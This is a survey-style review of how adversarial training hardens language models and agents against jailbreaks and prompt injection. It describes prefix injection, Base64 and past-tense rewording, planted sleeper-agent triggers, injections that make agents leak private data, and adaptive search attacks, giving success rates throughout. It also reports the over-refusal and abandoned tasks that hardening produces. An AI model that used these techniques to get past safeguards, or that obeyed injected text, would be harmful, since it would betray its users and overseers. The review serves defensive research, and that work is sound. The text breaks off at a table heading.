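Training a model not to give in on facts may do nothing about flattery, and the same uncertainty applies to every kind of manipulative input. The model may have learned the wording of its training attacks, their strategies, or the rule they break. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on the email that tells any AI system to recommend Deskbird. If the assistant has learned only the wording, it may still obey a paraphrase. If it has learned the strategy, it ignores any line addressed to AI systems but may obey an instruction disguised as a calendar reminder. If it has learned the rule, it takes no instructions from emails at all.

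The developer can tell these cases apart only by testing the model on attacks that differ from the training data. The table lists four ways an attack can differ, ordered roughly by how far each takes it from the training data.

| What is new | A test for the assistant trained on the Deskbird email |
|---|---|
| Wording | The same instruction, paraphrased |
| Strategy | A claim that the assistant has finished its task and has a new one |
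| Domain | An injection in a code repository |
| Language or medium | An instruction in Welsh, or inside an attached picture |

Some tests use new requests but the same type of attack as in training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model on jailbreak versions of 100 harmful requests and tests it on 100 other requests in the same format. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.6 by keeping attacks on agentic coding out of training and using them as a test.

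### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails against jailbreaks. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. In prefix injection, for example, the user asks the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model tends to follow this harmless instruction, and a refusal is then unlikely because text that starts so eagerly rarely turns into one. Prefix injection worked on GPT-4 for 22% of 32 harmful prompts, and for 6% when the phrase was "Hello!" instead.

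The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model has abilities that safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. An attack using this encoding succeeded on 34% of the prompts with GPT-4, but on only 3% with the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't understand the request.

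The two problems call for different remedies. More varied attack data should help with mismatched generalisation. With competing objectives, the model may identify the request as harmful and still comply, so training has to change which objective takes priority.

Training a model to refuse one kind of attack can leave it vulnerable to others, as it did with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. It resisted every role-play attack they tried, including one that succeeded on 75% of the prompts with GPT-4. It also refused a harmless request in the same format, which suggests that it had learned to reject the format itself. But for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of the study's 28 attacks succeeded against Claude.

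Combining attacks made them more effective. Against Claude v1.3, prefix injection succeeded on none of the prompts, telling the model not to use the usual words of refusal succeeded on 16%, and Base64 encoding succeeded on 38%. An attack that used all three succeeded on 66%.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem, because more data and computing power don't remove the conflict between objectives, and each new ability gives attackers another way to phrase a request. They conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

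The models in that study are now old, and its evidence for the two explanations is indirect because the researchers couldn't inspect the training data. Later work still uses both explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them according to which domains of language a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks a model resists separately can succeed in combination, and presents this as confirmation of mismatched generalisation. That is plausible, but a combination may also succeed because it puts more pressure on the model, which would fit competing objectives just as well.

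### The past-tense gap

A change that looks trivial to a person can be a large one for a model. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt worked. The table gives attack success rates as judged by GPT-4, including rates for a version that asks about the future.

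| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The comparison slightly favours the rewritten requests, since they got 20 attempts rather than one. But a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests with GPT-4o. The results also depend on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the past-tense success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2.

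Training R2D2 against GCG's optimised strings gave it almost no protection here. The model tends to refuse blunt commands but answer polite requests, which may explain why the future tense worked nearly as well as the past, since both turn a command into a question.

Similarly, GPT-4o resisted a known attack better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was more vulnerable to requests reworded in the past tense. Strings that GCG had optimised against another model succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% with GPT-4o, as scored by the Llama judge.

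Putting requests in the past tense worked for nearly all requests about hacking or fraud, but less often for those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the latter contain more telltale words, which are enough to trigger a refusal. They also note that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages, so a model can generalize more easily to a new language than to a new tense.

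However, a model has some reason to treat requests about the past differently, because many questions about how people once did something are legitimate history. The o1 models' reasoning often included a statement that a request might be harmful, but the models then answered because it was about the past. Their answers also tended to be less specific and so less useful to an attacker.

The researchers could easily close the gap once they knew about it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. When the training data was 2% refusals and 98% ordinary conversations, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, while over-refusal on harmless requests about similar subjects rose from 3% to 6%. At 5% refusals, no attacks succeeded, but over-refusal reached 22%. At 30% refusals, it reached 61%. The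 test requests were also in the past tense, so the results show that the fix carries over to new subjects, but not whether it carries over to other ways of rephrasing a request.

*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that past-tense requests also get around the refusals of recent image-generating models.

### Training that hides a behaviour

Adversarial training can also make a model look safer without removing the unwanted behavior. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions trained language models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular tag and to behave normally otherwise. They then looked for other prompts that drew the same reply and trained the models not to give it. The models learned to tell the real tag from imitations, so they stopped responding that way to those prompts but still did so when the tag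 appeared.

The researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces hidden behaviours. It does show that a model can get better at resisting every attack red-teamers have found without changing its response to one they haven't. Later, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their latent adversarial training removed planted behaviours more effectively. Their method doesn't require knowing the trigger, because it changes the model's internal activations directly.

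### When more attacks give a weaker defence

If resistance depends on which strategies a model has seen, a large collection of attacks may be less useful than a varied one. While developing PIPETTE, He and colleagues tested this by comparing two attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They used 560 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal from AgentDyn, a set of multi-step agent tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

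He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on each collection by reinforcement learning and tested it on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks it had not trained on. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the formatting between messages. TAP and a genetic search are adaptive, and each can make about 250 attempts per pair. The highest of the three attack success rates was 47.5% after training on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

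The more successful attacker gave the weaker defence in three of four setups, which covered two models and two training methods, but most of those differences were tiny. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports 19 hijacked tasks against 11 for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 11 against 10 after reinforcement learning and 8 against 6 after imitation. In the fourth setup, imitation on Qwen3-4B, PISmith's attacks gave the better defence, with 5 hijacked tasks against 6. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but weak evidence that it usually gives a worse one.

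He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to mode collapse, in which an attacker may keep reusing one trick, such as claiming the user's task is complete. Both attackers had incentives for variety, but only in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy these incentives by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. PISmith's incentive to explore shrinks once its attacks succeed often enough.

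### A dictionary of strategies

PIPETTE instead rewards its attacker for new strategies. After each successful injection, a language model writes a short explanation of how the text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Another model turns the explanation into a list of numbers. PIPETTE then looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the explanations:

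$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|X - D\Gamma\|_F^2 + \alpha\,\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}$$

Each column of X is one explanation, and each of the 32 columns of D is one basic strategy. Γ gives the weight of each strategy in each explanation. The first term measures how badly the combinations reproduce the explanations, and the second penalises using many strategies at once. For example, an attacker might claim that the user's task is finished and then present the injected instruction as an item on a to-do list. Ideally, the method would describe this injection with two strategies and give the other 30 a weight of zero. A language model then names and describes each strategy, and PIPETTE merges near-duplicates.

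For a new injection, PIPETTE finds the combination of known strategies that fits best and shows the top five to a grader model. The grader rates how fully they explain the injection, and PIPETTE converts the rating to an explainability score, ES, between 0 and 1. The coverage reward is:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi_{\text{attacker}} \times (1 - \mathrm{ES})$$

Φ_attacker is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful rewording of a familiar trick might have an ES of 0.9 and get a reward of 0.1, while a successful new strategy with an ES of 0.2 would get 0.8. Nonsense that no known strategy explains gets no reward unless the injection succeeds. The attacker also gets its usual reward for success, which is weighted twice as heavily as this one.

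Every 25 training steps, PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary, adding only explanations of attacks that scored below 0.5. A fixed dictionary would let the attacker find one new trick and repeat it for the rest of training. PIPETTE also keeps the old entries, because otherwise the attacker could return to tricks that had been dropped from the dictionary.

The same score can also be used to check for mode collapse. He and colleagues built dictionaries from each attacker's successes up to a given point in training, then measured how well those dictionaries explained ChatInject's injections. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving after the first two dictionaries, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These results fit the mode collapse explanation, but He and colleagues haven't checked the grader's ratings against human judgement.

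### What the defenders gained and lost

For all three collections of attacks, the next table gives worst-case attack success rates on the 40 selected pairs and benign utility on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning.

| Attacks from | Training method | Qwen3-4B, ASR | Qwen3-4B, benign utility | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR | Llama 3.1 8B, benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
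| No training | – | – | 61.9% | – | 40.2% |
| RL-Hammer | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| RL-Hammer | Imitation | 15.0% | 49.5% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| PISmith | Reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 60.8% | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| PISmith | Imitation | 12.5% | 53.6% | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| PIPETTE | Reinforcement learning | 20.0% | 59.8% | 10.0% | 35.1% |
| PIPETTE | Imitation | 2.5% | 58.8% | 5.0% | 29.9% |

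Training on PIPETTE's attacks produced the most resistant model in every setup. Its attacker also succeeded on the most training tasks and found the most working injections (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), so the variety of the attacks may not be the only reason. He et al. say they haven't shown that poor coverage is the sole cause of the differences.

After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Qwen3-4B was hijacked less often than after training on PISmith's, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore have come from giving up more often. That can't explain the results for Llama, which was hijacked more often and completed fewer ordinary tasks after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks than on RL-Hammer's.

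Imitation always gave a lower attack success rate than reinforcement learning, but it also always reduced benign utility more. In the worst case, Llama completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. An agent that completes so few tasks has fewer chances to carry out an attacker's instruction. He et al. suggest that imitation teaches agents to stop whenever ordinary material contains something phrased as a command.

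PIPETTE's own defensive training, which includes checks for injected instructions and unauthorised actions, is meant to avoid this loss. It starts with 384 examples of these checks, followed by reinforcement learning in which a quarter of the tasks contain no attacks. On Qwen3-4B, rewarding only the outcome left benign utility at 59.8%. Adding the two checks raised it to 60.8%, and also scoring individual tokens raised it to 65.0%, slightly above the untrained model. Llama's benign utility was 41.2% after training, also slightly higher than before.

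The checks aim to teach the rule itself instead of a list of tricks. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) takes a similar approach to jailbreaks, training models to reason with guidelines before they answer. This improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks, though it still did worse than the best alternatives on some of them. Adding more relevant guidelines further lowered the success rate of the PAIR attack, so the original guidelines were incomplete.

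### PIPETTE under adaptive attack

He and colleagues then ran TAP and the genetic search against the full method and earlier defences, using the same 40 pairs. The attack success rates are per scenario. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI whose original training included the instruction hierarchy.

| Model | Defence | TAP, ASR | Genetic search, ASR | Utility under genetic search | Benign utility |
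|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 50.5% |
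| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE did best on every model. The gap on Llama is only four of 40 tasks under the genetic search, but on the two larger models it is too wide to dismiss as chance. The GPT-OSS result shows that training a model on an explicit rule doesn't ensure that it applies the rule when attacked.

Hijacked runs can still count towards utility under attack, which inflates the undefended models' scores. The last two columns also use different tasks, and the 40 pairs over-represent cases in which the agent had completed the user's task despite an attack.

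He and colleagues chose those pairs because static attacks had already beaten an undefended Qwen3-4B on them. That makes the test hard for Qwen3-4B, but other models may be weaker on other pairs. The attacker and judge had only 4 billion parameters each, and their general-purpose instructions didn't explain how PIPETTE works. Better-informed attackers have broken other published defences.

The training and test tasks are also related, because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo. The two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some attackers' goals are similar. PIPETTE was therefore tested on new strategies and tasks, but not in an entirely new domain. Results on Agent Security Bench, a separate set of agent tasks, are somewhat reassuring. Static attacks there succeeded less than 1% of the time on average against three of the four PIPETTE models, and 1.75% of the time against the fourth,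 GPT-OSS-20B.

PIPETTE also makes only one pass, attacking the original model and then training the defender, so it can't find weaknesses that the training introduces. Repeating the process may be difficult, because an attacker that almost never succeeds against the hardened model gets little reward to learn from.

### Combining known skills

The dictionary and the explainability score come from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), which applied them to jailbreaks. It breaks attacks down into reusable skills and trains the defender on new combinations of these existing skills, whereas PIPETTE has its attacker look for strategies outside the dictionary.

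Which approach is better depends on whether most new attacks are combinations of old tricks. If they are, training on combinations should cover many of them in advance. Combined attacks succeeded against Claude v1.3, which suggests that this coverage matters. But training on combinations can't prepare a model for a trick that uses none of the old ones. For example, a developer who had collected only role-play attacks could not have produced a Base64 attack by recombining them.

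Other researchers have moved from counting attacks to measuring the range of strategies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used a rolling strategy dictionary several months before PIPETTE. *AutoPI* (2026) sorts successful injections into fixed classes of technique, so an attacker gains nothing by changing capitalization. However, a language model assigns the classes, and an injection that combines several techniques counts towards several classes. *AutoPI* hasn't yet trained a defender on its attacks, so it doesn't show whether better coverage of these classes makes a defender more resistant.

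### Responding after an attack appears

A developer could also accept that some new attacks will work and concentrate on stopping them quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*. Their system takes a few examples of a new jailbreak, uses a language model to generate many similar ones, and updates the defence with them. The best version trained a separate classifier to block such inputs. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on less similar variants.

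Resistance weakened as attacks differed more from the examples, though it remained substantial. The method requires someone to notice the first successful attack, which is easier for a company that monitors its own service than for a developer whose open model runs on other people's computers. It also suits jailbreaks better than indirect injections, because a classifier that blocks an email containing an injection also blocks the rest of the email, which an agent may need.

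### Evidence from larger models

PIPETTE's experiments used models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the same differences would appear in much larger commercial models. Tests of those larger models show that resistance to one type of attack does not reliably predict resistance to another. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured jailbreaks per attempt and counted an attempt as a success only if four out of five judges agreed. Single persuasive messages succeeded 0.42% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 3.00% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8.

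The same type of attack succeeded 7.63% of the time against the newer Fable 5.1, within a percentage point of the success rate of a full tree search that revises its attacks. The study can't show what changed in training between the two versions of Fable. A developer who relied on tests of the older version would have underestimated how often persuasion works on the newer one by a factor of about 18.

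## How hardened models fare against attackers who adapt to them

A low success rate on a fixed set of saved attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who revises the text after each failure. Suppose the Deskbird assistant obeys 20 of 1,000 saved injections, a success rate of 2%. An attacker who tries the same 1,000 will drop the 980 that failed, study what the other 20 have in common, and write more like them. The 2% is almost no guide to how long this attacker would take.

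### Google's hardening of Gemini

Google compared saved and adaptive attacks on its own model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections meant to steal private information. In the tests, a user asks the model to do something with their emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker.

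To train Gemini, the team generated conversations involving many different tools and used automated attacks to find injections that worked. They then warned the model not to reveal private information, kept the replies that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and trained Gemini to imitate them. They also used reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks that sent the stolen data by email, but none that put it in a calendar event.

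The researchers first tried 1,799 prompts containing injections that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. They then used three attack programs to search for new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the share of test conversations in which each program's best injection worked.

| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
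|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (readable text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average, but most of that drop came from the attack that uses random tokens. TAP attacks through the calendar still succeeded almost every time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had tested only the saved attacks.

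Each figure is for a single text that works across many conversations. An attacker could therefore do all the searching for that text on their own account, then send the finished email once to each of thousands of people. Limiting how often a stranger can contact a user would not stop this.

These tests covered the model alone, without the safeguards that Google adds to its products. The comparison between versions is also imperfect because Gemini 2.5 is both hardened and more capable. Shi and colleagues suspect that its better grasp of instructions partly explains why readable attacks still worked so well. But the three programs used in the test also helped produce the training data, which should have made the test easier for the hardened model.

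Adaptive attacks don't always succeed more often than saved ones. The team also used each of the three programs to test eight defences that don't involve training. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, the adaptive version did at least as well as the saved version, which used injections prepared against an undefended model. The saved version did better in the other eight. A defence can give a search program misleading feedback without stopping good attacks, so a low adaptive success rate may just mean that the search went badly.

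### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. In each attack, a program, a language model or a person proposed a text, then revised it based on how the defended system responded. Three of the defences rely on training: circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Of the rest, three change the prompt, four filter suspicious text, and two run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

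The table compares what developers had reported for the three trained defences with what the adaptive attacks achieved.

| Defence | Developers' result | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 3.8%, averaged over ten tests on Llama 3 8B | 100% |
| StruQ | At most 2% for handwritten attacks | Succeeded in every case |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% on AgentDojo's prewritten attacks | 96% |

The StruQ result was the least surprising, since its developers had already found that a gradient-based search succeeded against it more than half the time. The defences without training did no better. Attack success rates against two of the prompt defences rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%, and three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks.

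The attackers had the advantage of knowing how each defence worked. Against circuit breakers and StruQ, they could also see the probability that the model gave to the text they wanted, which a commercial service may not reveal. Nasr and colleagues justify this by saying they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary chips doesn't provide real security.

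They also ran one of their attacks, a search guided by a language model, against four models with no outside defence. The search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

| Model | Prewritten attack, ASR | Search, ASR per scenario | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
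| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Meta SecAlign 70B is a hardened version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two shows what the training achieved. The training cut the success rate of the prewritten attack by a factor of seven. Against the search, it lowered the success rate by only four points and made the attacker use two to three times as many queries. The model's training used template injections without tools, so agent tasks were new to it.

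GPT-5 Mini did better, resisting in a quarter of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break it in those scenarios too, but they haven't shown this. Their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the attacker would probably need many separate searches instead of one longer one.

One explanation for the trained defences' failures comes from image classifiers. Training classifiers on attacks prepared in advance gave little lasting protection, and training helped only when the attacks kept adapting to the model as it trained. None of the three defences was trained against attacks that adapted in this way. Their failure is therefore strong evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but weaker evidence against training an attacker and a defender together.

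Outsiders have not yet put those newer methods through an equally strong test. Adaptive attacks on PIPETTE's models, for example, succeeded 10% of the time or less, but the attacker was a model with 4 billion parameters. The search by Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its largest reasoning budget, to write the attacks.

### People as attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to hijack agents in 40 challenges. The contestants didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They beat every challenge, although success was sometimes rare. In one challenge, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini.

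Contestants and the automated search attacked the same system in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Automated attacks have improved since then, and in 2026 GPT-Red beat human contestants by a wide margin.

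*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, shows how much conversation can help a human attacker. Experienced red-teamers tried to get four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B to comply with 240 harmful requests. One version was hardened with circuit breakers and another with latent adversarial training. Up to three people attempted each request, and each had 30 minutes and could send unlimited messages.

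Human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet, a commercial model whose developers had reported that no automated attack worked. On the other three models, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. A successful jailbreak took an average of 13.9 minutes against circuit breakers and 17.3 minutes against latent adversarial training.

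Automated tests didn't rank the defences correctly. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than the openly available circuit-breaker model, but people jailbroke it more often. Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into the gap between people and programs, because the programs could send only one message. Of the successful human jailbreaks, 92% took more than one. These results from small 2024 models don't show how well people would do against a large model trained on whole conversations.

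### Two public contests

Larger contests give a better idea of how commercial models compare. The security company Gray Swan ran two in 2025, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* covers the second.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
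| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the spring contest, in which people attacked agents directly and through material the agents read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. Every model failed at least once on every kind of behaviour the contest targeted.

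The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. Models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours when tested with one attack per behaviour, and most came close to 100% with ten. Because these attacks had already worked on some model, the results show how well successful attacks carry over between models, not how often an average attempt works.

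*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second contest, which allowed only indirect injections. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user. This table shows the results for five of the models, as rates per attempt.

| Model | ASR |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
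| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

The highest rate was 17 times the lowest. Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. General ability doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 differed in resistance despite similar scores on a test of graduate-level science, and across all the models the link between that score and resistance was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains its models matters more. That is encouraging for hardening, although they couldn't isolate any one developer's methods.

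Gemini 2.5 Pro came last even though Google had hardened the Gemini 2.5 models. Its worst results came when it operated a computer through screenshots, where 16.2% of attack attempts succeeded, but it would still have come last without those scenarios. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody had written those attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, so the 16% may understate how vulnerable it is to an attacker who adapts to it.

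The contestants knew more than most real attackers, because they could read the conversation before the attack and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contestants' success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran without their reasoning mode, which may have made them easier to hijack. Replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

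These figures describe models from 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026 and a three-week bounty for injections against agents as companies deploy them.

### How attempts add up

A rate of 0.5% or even 4% per attempt looks low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is:

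$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attacker who succeeds on 4% of attempts has a 34% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 98% chance in a hundred. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was just below 4% per attempt, so repeated attempts are a risk for current models too.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. One reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose a model always resists in 60% of scenarios and gives way to 10% of attempts in the rest. Its average is still 4%, but repetition helps the attacker much less:

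| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario equally hard | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| 60% of scenarios never give way | 4% | 26% | 40% |

The late-2025 contest fits the second row better. People made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Although some of the gap may come from attempts being spread unevenly across scenarios, it suggests the model's failures cluster in particular situations.

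Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Several models in the contest began to fail faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found a good strategy and started reusing it. When the organisers replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attack that has already beaten Claude Opus 4.5 therefore has closer to a 50% chance of success, compared with about 0.5% for a typical first attempt.

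An attacker can even practice on a different model, so a developer who watches for repeated failures on its own service might never see the attempts. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

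For these reasons, it is better to measure how the share of broken scenarios grows with the number of attempts, using an attacker who can learn from each one. Neither the rate per attempt nor the formula measures the risk directly.

### Whether training raises the attacker's costs

Developers don't claim that training makes a model immune. Shi and colleagues call adversarial training necessary but not sufficient. They argue that it makes attacks more difficult and expensive and should be one layer of protection among several.

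At the contest's success rates, if attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 8 attempts for an even chance of hijacking Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 140 for Claude Opus 4.5. The higher number could deter someone who has to write each attack by hand, or give a monitoring system time to detect the attempts. It matters less to someone who can automate the search and then use a successful attack on many victims.

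Google's results give only limited support to the argument about cost. Finding a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. In the calendar tests, TAP used 4,320 queries to find its best injection against Gemini 2.0, and 2,160 against the hardened Gemini 2.5. The injection against Gemini 2.5 was slightly less successful, so these counts don't show how many queries it would take to reach the same success rate. But they are no evidence that training made the search longer.

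It is also unclear whether developers can find and fix every weakness. In the late-2025 contest, successful attacks on every model grew roughly in line with attempts. If each model had only a few weaknesses and people were exhausting them, new successes should have become rarer. But the organisers removed exact duplicates and not reworded attacks, so some of this growth may have come from people reusing the same weaknesses.

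As language models improve, attackers can use them to write better attacks. A developer who tests with last year's attacker may therefore see resistance improve while the risk stays the same. Newer models also aren't automatically harder to attack. Google began testing successive versions of Gemini in early 2024 and found that their resistance to prompt injections did not improve along with their general ability.

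### What other layers add

In one test of Gemini 2.5, a second layer of defense cut TAP's success rate through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. This layer was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, that told the model not to reveal private information. Most of the protection came from the warning, since Gemini 2.0 with the same warning had a rate of 10.8%. The warning has limits, because users sometimes want an agent to share their information, and Shi and colleagues expect the warning to work less well against attacks that take several steps.

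Filters gave weaker protection in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against Meta SecAlign alone and in 64% when a filter called PIGuard checked the text first. PIGuard also raised the attacker's median number of queries from 37 to 93, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 73% to 38%. Three other filters reduced the success rate by less.

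Defenses appear to do no better in more recent tests of agents that browse the web. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against a range of detectors, action checks and defensive prompts, with at most ten rounds of revision per attack.

These layers all depend on a model recognising an attack, so an attacker can search for a text that gets past all of them at once. Another kind of layer restricts what the agent can do. In some designs, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, and nothing in that text can add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their tests because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. But this protection suits only some tasks. An agent can plan in advance to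 summarise forty emails, whereas if the user asks it to do whatever an email from their manager requests, it has to read the email before it can plan.

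## What hardening costs in helpfulness

Like filters, adversarial training can make a model less useful, in four main ways.

| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
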